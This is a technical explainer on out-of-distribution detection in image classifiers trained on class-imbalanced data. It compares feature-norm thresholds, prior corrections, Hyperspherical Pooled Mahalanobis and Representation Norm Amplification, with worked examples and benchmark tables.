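An OOD image has no correct class, so its threshold depends on the label the classifier gives it. The detector would catch 85% of the OOD images labelled as head classes but only 38% of those labelled as tail classes. If 80% of OOD images received head labels, it would catch about 75% overall, almost the same as with a single threshold, while tail false alarms would fall from 27% to 5%.

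That calculation assumes the classifier labels every ID image correctly. A tail image mislabeled as a head class has to pass the head threshold, and 38% of such images would fail. Shin and Chung's cross-entropy network classified only 51% of rare-class images correctly. If the classifier gave head labels to half of the tail images in the example, the tail false alarm rate would be 21%, and most of the benefit would be lost.

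Rare classes also have too few images to set a reliable threshold. If the designer holds back n images of a class and sets the threshold at their smallest norm, the detector will reject 1/(n + 1) of new images from that class on average. Holding back all five images of the smallest class in CIFAR100-LT would leave none for training and still give an expected false alarm rate of 17%. Reaching 5% would take 19 images. Classes of similar size could share a threshold, but only if their norms have similar distributions.

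### A general account of the bias

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined two kinds of error made by three detectors on CIFAR10-LT. ID images wrongly flagged as OOD tended to come from tail classes, and OOD images wrongly accepted as ID tended to receive head-class labels. Liu, Fu and colleagues derive a single formula that accounts for both errors.

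Let P(i|x) be the probability that image x is in-distribution, and P(y|x, i) the probability that it belongs to class y if it is. The probability that x is an ID image of class y is then

P(y|x) = P(y|x, i) · P(i|x)

As in logit adjustment, dividing by the class frequency π_y gives the probability for balanced classes:

P_bal(y|x) = γ_y(x) · P(y|x) / π_y

With K classes, the factor γ_y(x) is 1/K times the ratio of P_bal(x|y) to P(x|y). This ratio allows for the possibility that a small class's training images don't represent the whole class. Adding up the balanced probabilities over all classes gives

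P_bal(i|x) = β(x) · P(i|x), where β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) · P(y|x, i) / π_y

The factor β(x) is the bias between the two detectors. When the classes are the same size, γ_y and π_y are both 1/K, so β is 1 and there is no bias. When class sizes differ, β is large for an image that probably belongs to a rare class and small for one that looks like a common class.

Suppose two classes make up 90% and 10% of the training set, and γ is 1/2 for both. A tail image has class probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so β = ½(0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.1) = 4.1. An OOD image that resembles the head class has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, so β = 0.78. If the ordinary detector gives both images a 20% chance of being in-distribution, the correction raises the tail image to 82% and lowers the OOD image to 16%.

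The formula can give a probability above 100% when the detector starts from a higher probability. At 50%, the corrected value for the tail image would be 206%. The proof assumes that each image is equally common overall in balanced and imbalanced data, but tail images are more common when the classes are balanced. Without this assumption, and with γ fixed at 1/K, the same β multiplies the odds of being in-distribution instead of the probability. A starting probability of 50% then becomes 80%, or odds of 4.1 to 1, and the result cannot exceed 100%.

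Liu and colleagues deal with the problem by learning γ during training and penalising any corrected probability above 1. Their detector is an extra output g(x) on the classifier, trained on ID images and auxiliary outliers. The loss uses the adjusted output

g(x) − log[(β(x) − 1) · exp(g(x)) + β(x)]

For a tail image with β = 2 and g = 0, the adjustment subtracts log 3, or 1.10, so the network has to raise g further to reach the same loss. For an outlier with β = 0.8 and g = 0, it adds 0.51, so the network has to lower g further. At test time the detector uses g alone.

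The ablation on CIFAR10-LT gives only limited support to the formula itself:

| Correction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 90.06 |
| In training, with constant γ | 89.75 |
| In training, with γ learned for each class | 92.04 |
| In training, with γ learned for each class and image | 92.23 |
| After training, with constant γ | 90.34 |
| After training, with γ estimated from another network | 90.86 |

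With γ held constant, class frequencies alone produced almost no gain. Nearly all of the gain came from learning γ, which class frequencies don't determine. The learned γ was higher for head classes, so it partly offset the division by class frequency. Liu and colleagues explain that a tail class's few training images cover only a small part of the class, which makes that part look more likely than it is.

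The method can also work with other scores. Liu and colleagues fitted a slope and an intercept to turn each score into an ID-or-OOD output, then trained with the same adjusted loss. This raised the AUROC from 90.27% to 91.41% for energy and from 88.26% to 89.30% for the Mahalanobis distance. The feature norm could also serve as the score, but they did not test it. They acknowledge that their method makes the errors more even but does not remove the imbalance.

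### Correcting for class frequency after training

Jiang and colleagues correct a trained network's scores without retraining it. They assume that an OOD image carries no information about the ID classes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each ID class given such an image is then that class's share of the training set. A network trained on imbalanced data should therefore predict the class frequencies π_c for an OOD image, not equal probabilities.

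The corrected softmax score is therefore max_c (p_c − π_c). With the same 90% and 10% classes, it changes the ranking of three images as follows:

| Image | Class probabilities | Maximum softmax | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Tail class | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Head class | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The ordinary score ranks the OOD image above the tail image, and the correction reverses that order. But the correction also moves the head image's score close to the OOD image's, because a head class's probability can't rise far above its frequency.

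For GradNorm, the same replacement gives

‖h‖₁ · Σ_c |p_c − π_c|

The correction leaves the feature norm unchanged, so it can compensate for a frequency effect in the norm but cannot remove it. For scores such as energy, which involve no direct comparison with equal probabilities, Jiang and colleagues multiply the score by 1 minus the cosine similarity between the softmax output and the class frequencies.

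On the ImageNet subset, the correction raised average AUROC from 71.3% to 76.1% for GradNorm and from 59.9% to 73.0% for energy, but only from 60.0% to 60.7% for the maximum softmax probability. With GradNorm, the tail classes gained far more than the head classes:

| OOD images | Head, before | Head, after | Tail, before | Tail, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.7 | 87.6 | 82.5 | 93.4 |
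| Scenes (SUN) | 73.1 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 81.8 |
| Scenes (Places) | 68.9 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 78.5 |
| Textures | 51.6 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 69.4 |

Detection for head classes got worse on both scene datasets, as we would expect from the two-class example. The assumption that an OOD image carries no information about the classes is also doubtful for near-OOD images. For example, a classifier trained on dog breeds can get some information from a photograph of a wolf, because the wolf looks more like some breeds than others.

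Shin and Chung object that the correction is hard to combine with training that removes the bias created by class imbalance, because the correction relies on that bias. For example, if logit adjustment works perfectly, an OOD image that carries no class information gets equal probabilities instead of the class frequencies. In the two-class example, both probabilities would be 0.5 and the corrected score would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the OOD image would look more familiar than the head image, which scores 0.09.

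In practice, training may leave enough bias for the correction to help. Jiang and colleagues report gains on networks trained with two other long-tail methods: LDAM, which requires larger margins for rare classes, and CMO, which creates extra rare-class images by pasting rare-class content onto backgrounds from common classes. They argue that such training rarely produces a fully balanced classifier. The objection is therefore strongest for methods that come close to removing the bias, and a designer who has used one should test the correction before relying on it.

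### Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis

Another option is to discard the norm and detect OOD images by direction. Peng and colleagues do this with Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis (HPM), which works on a finished network and needs no outliers. It has four steps:

1. Divide the feature vector of every training image by its norm, giving z = h/‖h‖.
2. Average the normalised vectors of each class to get its mean, μ_c.
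3. Subtract the class mean from each vector, and use these differences from all the classes together to estimate one covariance matrix Σ. Add a small constant λ to each diagonal entry.
4. Normalise the test image's vector and calculate its squared distance to the nearest class mean.

With N training images and K classes, the covariance matrix is

Σ = (1/(N − K)) · Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ + λI

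The distance has the same formula as the ordinary Mahalanobis score, with z in place of h.

Pooling the covariance across classes helps because tail classes have too few images to estimate their own. The covariance matrix of a class with n images can describe variation in at most n − 1 directions. In a ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature space, that means at most 49 directions for the smallest class in CIFAR10-LT, which has 50 images, and at most four for the smallest class in CIFAR100-LT, which has five.

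New images from a tail class can look extremely unusual when they differ from the class mean in a direction in which the training images did not vary. Suppose a new picture of a truck differs from the truck mean by 0.2 in such a direction. With λ = 0.001, that direction alone adds 0.2²/0.001 = 40 to the squared distance. If the variance pooled across classes is 0.04 in that direction, using it reduces the addition to 0.2²/(0.04 + 0.001), or about 1. Pooling assumes that trucks vary in much the same ways as other classes, but there are too few truck images for a better estimate.

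Peng and colleagues compared HPM with versions that use only one of the two changes. Their plain classifier was trained with logit adjustment and no outliers. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

| Score | Features | Covariance | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Raw | Separate for each class | 46.49 | 50.40 |
| Mahalanobis | Raw | Pooled | 45.39 | 54.81 |
| Mahalanobis | Normalised | Separate for each class | 77.65 | 71.95 |
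| HPM | Normalised | Pooled | 85.67 | 78.35 |
| Energy | – | – | 85.06 | 73.44 |
| Maximum softmax probability | – | – | 81.32 | 67.96 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the gain. It added 31 points on CIFAR10-LT with separate covariances and 40 with a pooled covariance. Pooling had little effect with raw features, but added 8 points on CIFAR10-LT and 6 on CIFAR100-LT with normalised ones. Peng and colleagues tested 22 combinations of network and dataset. Normalisation improved the pooled score in all of them, and pooling improved the normalised score in 18.

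These gains don't prove that class frequency caused the problem. Normalisation removes every difference in length, including differences within a class, and *Mahalanobis++* found that it also helped on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. To isolate the effect of frequency, one could divide each class's vectors by their average norm and leave the variation within the class alone.

The choice of baseline also makes HPM look newer than it is. The usual Mahalanobis score already pools the covariance, and Mahalanobis++ adds normalisation, so HPM is mainly a test of a known combination on long-tailed data.

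### Where energy still does better

Energy beat HPM in 7 of the 22 combinations. It did so in 5 of the 8 that used networks trained with outlier exposure, but in only 2 of the other 14. The table shows some of these comparisons. COCL, EAT and PATT are specialised training methods for detection on long-tailed data.

| Network | Outliers in training? | Training data | Energy | HPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
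| PATT | No | CIFAR10-LT | 90.17 | 86.78 |
| COCL | No | CIFAR10-LT | 76.38 | 70.58 |
| EAT | Yes | CIFAR10-LT | 78.29 | 70.22 |
| EAT | Yes | CIFAR100-LT | 68.04 | 63.39 |
| PASCL | No | CIFAR100-LT | 76.20 | 79.30 |
| PATT | No | CIFAR100-LT | 80.29 | 82.61 |

Peng and colleagues point out that energy depends only on the logits. With ten classes and 512 features, a feature vector can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Unlike energy, HPM can detect unusual features in those directions. Outlier exposure trains the network to produce different logits for unfamiliar images, which may explain why energy did better in most of those networks.

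On CIFAR100-LT, the plain classifier with HPM came within about 5% of the highest AUROC, PATT's 82.61%. It trained in about a twelfth of the time, judging by the efficiency scores that Peng and colleagues report.

HPM did much worse on a 100-class long-tailed subset of ImageNet, where the OOD images came from other ImageNet classes. It raised the plain classifier's AUROC from 52.9% to only 63.5%, compared with 88.3% for a network trained with PASCL. Specialised training can therefore still produce much better features, and changing the score cannot make up for features the network never learned.

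### Choosing a correction

The corrections differ in what they require and in which images they put at risk.

| Correction | Works on a finished network? | What it needs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding the norm, as in HPM | Yes | Features of the training images | Any useful information in the norm |
| A threshold or scale for each predicted class | Yes | Held-out images from every class | OOD images with tail labels, which pass more easily |
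| Class-prior correction | Yes | Class frequencies | Some accuracy in separating head classes from OOD images |
| Bias correction in training, as in Liu and colleagues | No | Real or synthetic outliers | The option of keeping the existing network |

Discarding the norm hurts detection more in some networks than in others. In Shin and Chung's tests, a detector would have lost little by discarding it after ordinary training on CIFAR10-LT, because the norm's AUROC was 71.0%, slightly below the softmax score's 72.7%.

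The norm may have been more useful on Jiang and colleagues' ImageNet subset, where GradNorm averaged 71.3%, compared with 60.0% for the divergence from equal probabilities on which it is based. They credit the gradient for the improvement. The gradient brings the norm into the score, which is a likely reason, but it also changes how the score uses the class probabilities.

Changing the training did better than correcting the scores in one direct comparison. On a MobileNet trained on the same ImageNet subset, Liu and colleagues' method averaged 79.5%, against 76.6% for the best version of the class-prior correction. They used synthetic outliers in this test, so the advantage did not depend on real ones. However, they acknowledge that OOD images encountered in deployment may differ from the outliers used in training.

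For a network that can't be retrained, normalised distance is the better starting point because it doesn't need a separate threshold for classes with few images. A class-specific norm threshold makes sense only if the norm adds information on that network and the classifier labels most rare-class images correctly. With either method, the designer should measure false alarms separately for rare classes, since a detector can meet its overall target on a validation set of mostly common classes while rejecting a quarter of the images from rare ones.

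## Representation Norm Amplification, step by step

The corrections described so far adjust or discard the feature norms a network produces. Shin and Chung instead change how the network is trained. Their method, Representation Norm Amplification (RNA), lengthens the feature vectors of ID images and uses auxiliary outliers only in batch normalisation. It then uses the norm to detect unfamiliar images, which leaves the logits available for handling rare classes.

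### The conflict between outlier exposure and logit adjustment

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on unusual images, while logit adjustment (LA) trains it to predict rare classes more readily. These aims conflict because images from rare classes also look unusual. Only 50 of the 12,406 training images in CIFAR10-LT show trucks, so a network has little basis for telling a new truck from an outlier.

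Shin and Chung measured the drop in accuracy with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10-LT. The rare classes are the smallest third, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.65 | 51.32 |
| OE | 74.85 | 57.60 |
| LA | 77.30 | 64.18 |
| LA and OE | 75.32 | 57.93 |
| PASCL, fine-tuned | 76.48 | 62.84 |
| RNA | 78.73 | 66.90 |

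Adding OE to LA lowered rare-class accuracy from 64.18% to 57.93%, almost the same as with OE alone. The combination also produced more false alarms than OE alone. Increasing the weight on the OE term from 0.01 to 1.0 improved detection but lowered accuracy.

PASCL, the contrastive method of Wang and colleagues, comes closer to solving both problems, but it uses two versions of the network. The false alarm rates reported above come from the network before it was fine-tuned for classification, and the accuracies come from the fine-tuned version.

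### How outliers dominate the updates to rare classes

The explanation that Shin and Chung give starts from the gradient for the weight vector w_c of class c. Suppose a batch has B ID images with feature vectors h_i and B outliers with feature vectors h′_i. With ordinary cross-entropy and OE, the gradient is

∂L/∂w_c = (1/B) Σ_i h_i (p_c(x_i) − y_ic) + (λ/B) Σ_i h′_i (p_c(x′_i) − 1/C)

Here y_ic is 1 if image i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, C is the number of classes and λ is the weight on OE. Gradient descent moves w_c against the gradient, so an image of class c pulls w_c towards its feature vector. An outlier also pulls w_c towards its feature vector if the network gives class c a probability below 1/C, and pushes w_c away if the probability is higher.

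A batch of 128 images from CIFAR10-LT contains on average about 52 airplanes and half a truck. Suppose that early in training the network predicts the class frequencies for every image, 40% for airplane and 0.4% for truck. Each truck image pulls on the truck weights with a strength of 0.996, so trucks contribute about 0.5 per batch. Each of 128 outliers pulls with a strength of 0.1 − 0.004 = 0.096. With λ = 0.5, the outliers contribute about 6.1, 12 times as much as the trucks.

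For the airplane weights, the airplanes contribute about 31 and the outliers about 19. The head class therefore learns mostly from its own images, while the tail class learns mostly from outliers. (This comparison assumes that all the feature vectors have the same length and that those within each group point the same way.)

Measurements in a network trained with LA and OE showed the same pattern. Early in training, outliers produced a larger gradient than ID images for the three smallest classes. The outliers had less effect on the weights of the three largest classes.

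Outliers can disturb the tail weights in this way, but the argument doesn't prove that this causes the final loss of accuracy. It treats the feature vectors as fixed, although training changes them too. When Shin and Chung added OE to ordinary cross-entropy, rare-class accuracy rose by more than six points. One possible reason is that outliers raise the logits of rare classes when a network starts out biased against them. Once LA has removed most of that bias, the outliers have less to correct, and their interference matters more.

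### The training procedure

RNA avoids this interference by leaving outliers out of the loss. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw equal numbers of ID images and auxiliary outliers. For the CIFAR experiments, this means 128 of each.
2. Pass them through the network together, so that every batch normalisation layer calculates its mean and variance from the mixture.
3. Calculate the loss from the ID feature vectors alone.
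4. Update the network's weights by gradient descent.

The loss is

L = L_LA + λ · mean over ID images of [−log(1 + ‖g(h)‖)]

L_LA is the logit-adjusted loss, and λ is 0.5 in all the main experiments. The function g, used only during training, is a small two-layer network that takes the feature vector h as input. At test time, the classifier picks the class with the largest logit, and the detector uses −‖h‖ as its OOD score.

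Shin and Chung also remove the learned scale and shift from every batch normalisation layer. When kept, these parameters grew large and lengthened the vectors of both ID and OOD images. Without them, the network has to separate ID from OOD images to lengthen the ID vectors.

The outliers for the CIFAR sets are 300,000 random web images with the CIFAR classes removed. For ImageNet-LT, they are about 518,000 images from 500 other ImageNet classes.

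### Why the push weakens as vectors grow

Let r be the length of the projected vector g(h). The amplification term for one image is −log(1 + r), and its slope is

d/dr [−log(1 + r)] = −1/(1 + r)

The slope is negative at every length, so lengthening the vector always lowers the loss. The size of the slope is 0.5 at r = 1, 0.1 at r = 9 and 0.01 at r = 99. The gradient with respect to g(h) lies along the same line as the vector and has the same size as the slope, because moving along a vector's own direction is the fastest way to change its length.

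The logarithmic loss has no lower limit. Increasing the norm from 9 to 19 lowers the loss by 0.69, and so does increasing it from 99 to 199. But each extra unit of length lowers the loss by less than the one before, which Shin and Chung say helps training settle.

The same property gives short vectors a stronger push than long ones. A tail image with r = 4 gets a gradient of 0.2, twice that of a head image with r = 9. If rare classes have short vectors, each of their images therefore gets a stronger push. But the loss averages over training images and the amplification term does not correct for class frequency, so a class with 100 times as many images still contributes far more of the total gradient. This fits the earlier finding that RNA still raised more false alarms for rare classes than on average.

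### One coordinate in batch normalisation

The loss has no term that shortens outlier vectors, so the shortening has to come from batch normalisation. Suppose one coordinate entering the last batch normalisation layer is 3 for every ID image and 1 for every outlier, and the batch has equal numbers of both. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the ID value becomes (3 − 2)/1 = +1 and the outlier value becomes (1 − 2)/1 = −1. The ReLU then keeps the +1 and replaces the −1 with zero.

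If there are four ID images for every outlier, the mean rises to 2.6 and the standard deviation falls to 0.8. The ID value becomes +0.5 and the outlier value −2. The ReLU still sets the outlier value to zero, but the ID value is half as large as before. With four outliers for every ID image, the ID value would be +2 and the outlier value −0.5.

Without outliers, normalisation sets the coordinate's average over ID images to zero, so the network can raise it for some ID images only by lowering it for others. When outliers are included, they can fall below the mean, which lets nearly all the ID images rise above it.

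Riedi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026), in *The Provable Unsupervised Learning Rule Known as Batch Normalization*, describe how subtracting the batch mean forces the boundary between a unit's active and inactive sides to pass through that mean, whatever the labels or the loss. In RNA, the batch mean lies between the familiar and unfamiliar images. Shin and Chung tracked the values entering the last normalisation layer and found that its running mean settled between the averages of the two groups.

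Ordinary training lacks this safeguard because the statistics come only from ID images. *ReAct* (2021) reports that applying those statistics to OOD images can trigger abnormally high activations, and identifies this as a basic cause of overconfidence. It caps large activations after training, whereas RNA changes the statistics during training.

PASCL corrects the mixed statistics in its second stage by retraining the batch normalisation layers and the final layer on ID images alone, so that the running averages fit the ID data again. RNA has to keep the mixed statistics because they are part of its detector.

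The one-coordinate example leaves out the shortcut in a standard ResNet block, which adds the block's input to the normalised values before the last ReLU, so the cut-off isn't exactly the batch mean. The shortcut also seems to supply much of the norm. Without a learned scale, each normalised coordinate has a mean square of 1 across the batch, and therefore at most 2 across the ID half. With 512 coordinates, the last normalisation layer alone could produce an average ID norm of at most √1,024, or 32, but the measured average on ID training images was 65. The shortcut carries values that have passed through earlier normalisation layers, where the same separation can take place.

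### Do outliers really contribute no gradient?

Shin and Chung write that outliers provide no gradients for updating the network's parameters and affect only the running statistics. This is correct for the final layer, because there is no batch normalisation between the feature vector and the logits. The gradient for each class's weights therefore depends only on ID feature vectors, so outliers can no longer move the truck weights towards their own feature vectors.

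For the earlier layers, the claim conflicts with how batch normalisation works. During training, a layer normalises with the mean and variance of the current batch and uses the running averages only at test time. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, implements it this way. The normalised value of an ID image therefore depends on the outliers in its batch, and so does the loss.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, the paper that introduced the technique, derive the resulting gradient. For an input x_i in a batch of m values, with normalised value x̂_i, it is

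∂L/∂x_i = (1/σ) ∂L/∂x̂_i + (2(x_i − μ)/m) ∂L/∂σ² + (1/m) ∂L/∂μ

where μ and σ² are the batch mean and variance (ignoring a small constant added to the variance). At the last normalisation layer, the first term is zero for an outlier, because the loss ignores its output. The other two terms come from the shared mean and variance and are usually not zero. The gradient then flows back through the outlier's activations to the weights that produced them.

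Suppose a batch contains two ID images, with values of 4 and 2 at one coordinate, and two outliers, each with a value of 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the normalized ID values are 1.63 and 0, which total 1.63. If the network changed so that both outliers had a value of 0, the normalized ID values would be 1.51 and 0.30, which total 1.81. A loss that rewards larger normalized ID values can therefore fall when the weights change to lower the outliers' raw values, even if the ID images' raw values stay the same.

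If a loss rewards a higher total of normalised ID values, its average push on the outliers is always downwards or zero. It is zero when all the values within each group are the same. In the earlier example, where every ID value is 3 and every outlier is 1, lowering the outliers to 0 would leave the normalised values at +1 and −1.

The published algorithm passes both groups through the network in one step and shows no operation that blocks this gradient. An implementation could block it by treating the outliers' activations as constants. Users can check by calculating the gradient of the ID loss with respect to the outlier images' pixels. If it isn't zero, the outliers are affecting the network's training.

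The indirect gradient pushes the network toward features that respond weakly to outliers, which a change in the running averages alone would not do. It also means outliers can still shape the features that classification and detection share, so RNA separates the two tasks less completely than Shin and Chung suggest.

### Lengthening ID vectors or shortening outlier vectors

Objectosphere penalises the length of outlier vectors directly. Shin and Chung compared three networks that used LA on CIFAR10-LT, one with their amplification term, one with a term that shortens outlier vectors, and one with both. FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

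| Terms added to LA | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy | Mean norm, ID test | Mean norm, OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten outlier vectors | 82.68 | 55.05 | 77.82 | 28.84 | 14.55 |
| Both | 84.03 | 41.59 | 72.92 | 43.65 | 13.14 |
| Lengthen ID vectors (RNA) | 92.90 | 29.18 | 78.73 | 43.79 | 0.67 |

The network trained with amplification alone produced the shortest OOD test vectors, even though it had no term for shortening outliers. Its ratio of ID to OOD norms was about 65, compared with 3.3 for the network with both terms and 2.0 for the one with shortening alone.

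The activation ratios may help explain the difference. With shortening alone, 55% of the coordinates were active for both ID and OOD images, so the network had made the OOD coordinates smaller without making more of them inactive. For OOD images, 18% were active with both terms and 2% with amplification alone.

It is less clear why adding the shortening term to RNA made the result worse. A direct penalty may lead the network to suppress features specific to the training outliers, which would help less with other OOD images. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and it isn't a full comparison with Objectosphere, whose loss has other terms.

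### How much depends on the outliers

RNA needs outliers in its batches to work well. Shin and Chung also tried training without outliers, and with random crops of the training images in place of outliers, each covering 5% to 25% of the original image.

| Images used as outliers | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.57 | 79.32 |
| Random crops of training images | 83.57 | 78.13 |
| 300,000 random images | 92.90 | 78.73 |

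Without outliers, RNA was only 2.9 points better than the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network. This agrees with the one-coordinate example, in which ID images alone cannot all rise above their own mean. The crops recovered almost half of the AUROC lost by removing outliers, so they are a reasonable substitute when no outside images are available. Accuracy was highest without outliers, though the differences were small.

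Having outliers mattered more than where they came from. When ImageNet-RC replaced the original outlier collection, AUROC (92.53%) and accuracy (78.67%) stayed close to their earlier values, and FPR95 improved from 29.18% to 23.61%.

The number of outliers per batch had a modest effect. The second column of the next table gives the values that the one-coordinate example predicts after normalisation, first for ID images and then for outliers. The activation ratios are percentages.

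| ID images : outliers | Predicted values | AUROC | FPR95 | Norm, ID | Norm, OOD | Active, ID | Active, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 : 32 | +0.50, −2.00 | 91.87 | 35.37 | 36.55 | 2.56 | 54.55 | 6.10 |
| 128 : 64 | +0.71, −1.41 | 92.62 | 31.50 | 38.28 | 1.89 | 56.31 | 3.46 |
| 128 : 128 | +1.00, −1.00 | 92.90 | 29.18 | 43.79 | 0.67 | 62.64 | 2.08 |
| 128 : 256 | +1.41, −0.71 | 93.04 | 27.89 | 55.08 | 0.70 | 75.34 | 1.43 |
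| 128 : 512 | +2.00, −0.50 | 92.95 | 27.64 | 64.12 | 0.45 | 72.26 | 1.12 |

ID norms rose with the share of outliers, as predicted, but by a factor of 1.75 instead of 4. In a real network, a coordinate varies from image to image within each group, so the two groups never separate as cleanly as in the example. Using more outliers than ID images improved detection only a little and made every batch larger.

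Shin and Chung also measured where the running mean lay between the two groups by dividing its distance from the ID average by its distance from the OOD average. This ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.90 down the table. It would have risen from 0.25 to 4 if the running mean were the average of the measured images. The increase supports their account, but the running mean was closer to the ID average than the batch proportions imply. This could be because they measured the averages on test images, which differ from the images that set the running mean.

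### What happened with only 300 outliers

The batch proportions can stay the same while the pool of different outliers shrinks. Shin and Chung varied the size of the pool for CIFAR10-LT:

| Outliers in the pool | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 67.75 | 74.26 | 45.82 | 39.47 |
| 3,000 | 91.10 | 37.54 | 80.18 | 74.98 |
| 30,000 | 92.90 | 29.46 | 79.01 | 68.32 |
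| 300,000 | 92.90 | 29.18 | 78.73 | 66.90 |

With 300 outliers, overall accuracy fell to 45.82%, far below ordinary training. This is hard to explain if the outliers only set the mean and variance, because 300 images are enough to estimate both fairly well. If gradients also flow through the outliers, the network could adapt to those 300 images, since each would appear about 41 times in one pass over the ID data.

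Alternatively, the network may have been undertrained. If each pass ended when the outliers ran out, it would have received only two or three updates per pass instead of about 97. Recording the number of updates would show whether this happened.

With 3,000 outliers, rare-class accuracy was eight points higher than with 300,000, while AUROC was only 1.8 points lower. A designer who cares most about recognising rare classes has reason to test a smaller pool before collecting a very large one.

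### Training images, test images and the choice of weight

RNA lengthens the feature vectors of training images more than those of new images. The next table compares three versions of the amplification term, which use the norm of the feature vector directly, the norm after a linear layer, and the norm after the usual two-layer network.

| Norm in the loss | ID training | ID test | Training outliers | House numbers | AUROC | Accuracy |
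|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vector itself | 79.89 | 59.31 | 7.93 | 4.61 | 92.18 | 80.11 |
| After a linear layer | 66.29 | 46.32 | 2.59 | 1.30 | 92.78 | 77.63 |
| After a two-layer network | 65.14 | 45.90 | 2.53 | 0.93 | 92.90 | 78.73 |

The middle four columns give average norms of the feature vector. The ID norm was 26% to 30% lower on test images than on training images. Some of this difference may come from memorised details that new images lack. Some may also come from rare classes having shorter vectors, since the training set consists mostly of head-class images and the test set is balanced. Separate averages for head and tail classes would distinguish the two causes.

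The two-layer network was meant to stop ID norms from growing too much, and it did reduce them. Without it, though, the norms still stayed finite and detection was almost as good. Using the feature norm directly gave the highest accuracy of the three variants, including 69.87% on rare classes, but a worse FPR95 of 33.54%.

The weight λ also balances the two goals. Shin and Chung tried ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. Detection was poor at the lowest values and stable above 0.2. As λ rose, classification accuracy fell on CIFAR10-LT, fell more steeply on CIFAR100-LT, and hardly changed on ImageNet-LT. So amplification can reduce accuracy, though by less than OE does at the settings they used.

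RNA can also be used to fine-tune a trained network. After ten more passes with the RNA loss, networks trained on CIFAR10-LT reached AUROCs of 90.3% to 90.5%, about two points below full training, which makes fine-tuning a reasonable shortcut on this dataset. The losses were greater on the larger ImageNet-LT, where three more passes gave an AUROC of at most 72.2%, compared with 75.6% for full training, and accuracy was at least about nine points lower.

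### Activation sparsity in reverse

In ordinary networks, ID images tend to activate fewer coordinates than OOD images, which is why Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm (NAN) divides by the number of active coordinates. RNA reverses this pattern. In one measurement, about 66% of the coordinates were active for CIFAR-10 images (ID) and 4% for house numbers (OOD). In the ablations, the figures were 63% to 66% and 2%.

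The reversal happens because normalisation centres each coordinate on the mean of the mixed batch. On most coordinates, ID images lie above that mean and outliers lie below it, so the ReLU sets most of an outlier's coordinates to zero.

NAN would therefore remove part of the signal that RNA creates. The average norm is 43.79 for ID images and 0.67 for OOD images, with 66% and 2% of the 512 coordinates active. If all the active coordinates of an image were equal, each would be about 2.4 for an ID image with these averages and 0.21 for an OOD image. The L2 norms would differ by a factor of 65, but the NANs would differ by a factor of 11. NAN would still rank these two images correctly. It is also undefined for a vector of zeros, which an RNA network can come close to producing for an unfamiliar image.

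### Networks without batch normalisation

RNA needs a layer that makes an image's features depend on the other images in the batch. Even with a ResNet, if training runs on several processors and each calculates its own batch statistics, each one needs a mixture of ID images and outliers. A processor that received only ID images would reproduce the version without outliers.

Vision transformers usually have layer normalisation, which uses the mean and variance of a single input's features, so an outlier in the batch has no effect on any other image. Since the RNA loss also excludes outliers, they would have no influence on training. The method would reduce to logit adjustment plus amplification, the combination that reached 75.57% without outliers in the ResNet-18.

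Layer normalisation can also restrict the norm that amplification is meant to increase. If a transformer ends with this layer and its output has 768 numbers, every vector has a norm of √768, or about 27.7, before the learned scale and shift. The scale can lengthen all the vectors equally, but this doesn't help a detector. The norms can differ only because the scale and shift affect some directions differently from others.

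One option is to add a term that shortens outlier vectors directly, which needs no batch normalisation, but in the ResNet-18 that approach reached AUROCs of only 82.68% and 84.03%. Another option is to place a batch normalisation layer and a ReLU between the transformer and its final linear layer. The outliers would then affect the ID features again, at least at that point. Shin and Chung tested only ResNets, so neither option has support from their experiments.

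Even so, a training method is most needed outside ordinary ResNets, because *Mahalanobis++* found the norm gap reversed in many recent ImageNet classifiers, including transformers.

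## How norm-based detection compares on long-tailed benchmarks

Representation Norm Amplification (RNA) combines a training method with a detection score, the feature norm, so a good benchmark result could come from either one. The fairest test is to compare several scores on networks trained in several ways. Unless stated otherwise, FPR95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of OOD images.

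### How the rival methods work

None of the main rivals uses the feature norm as its score, though the norm affects some of their scores indirectly.

PASCL, the contrastive method of Wang and colleagues, builds on outlier exposure (OE) and logit adjustment (LA). Its loss pushes tail-class images away from auxiliary outliers and pulls tail-class images of the same class together. It uses the maximum softmax probability as its out-of-distribution score.

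Balanced energy learning (BEL) extends EnergyOE, which trains a network to give in-distribution images low energy and outliers high energy. BEL puts more weight on outliers that the network assigns to common classes. BEL's energy score reflects the feature norm more than PASCL's softmax score does.

*EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang) adds several output classes reserved for outliers, for example 30 beside the 100 classes of CIFAR100-LT. During training, it labels each outlier with whichever extra class currently has the highest logit, so dissimilar outliers need not share a class. It also pastes tail-class images onto backgrounds from outliers or head classes, which trains the network to rely on the object. Its OOD score is the total probability of the extra classes, averaged over three classifiers that share features.

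COCL uses a single outlier class. According to Shin and Chung, it also corrects the logits and uses two contrastive losses, one to separate outliers from tail classes and one to separate them from head classes.

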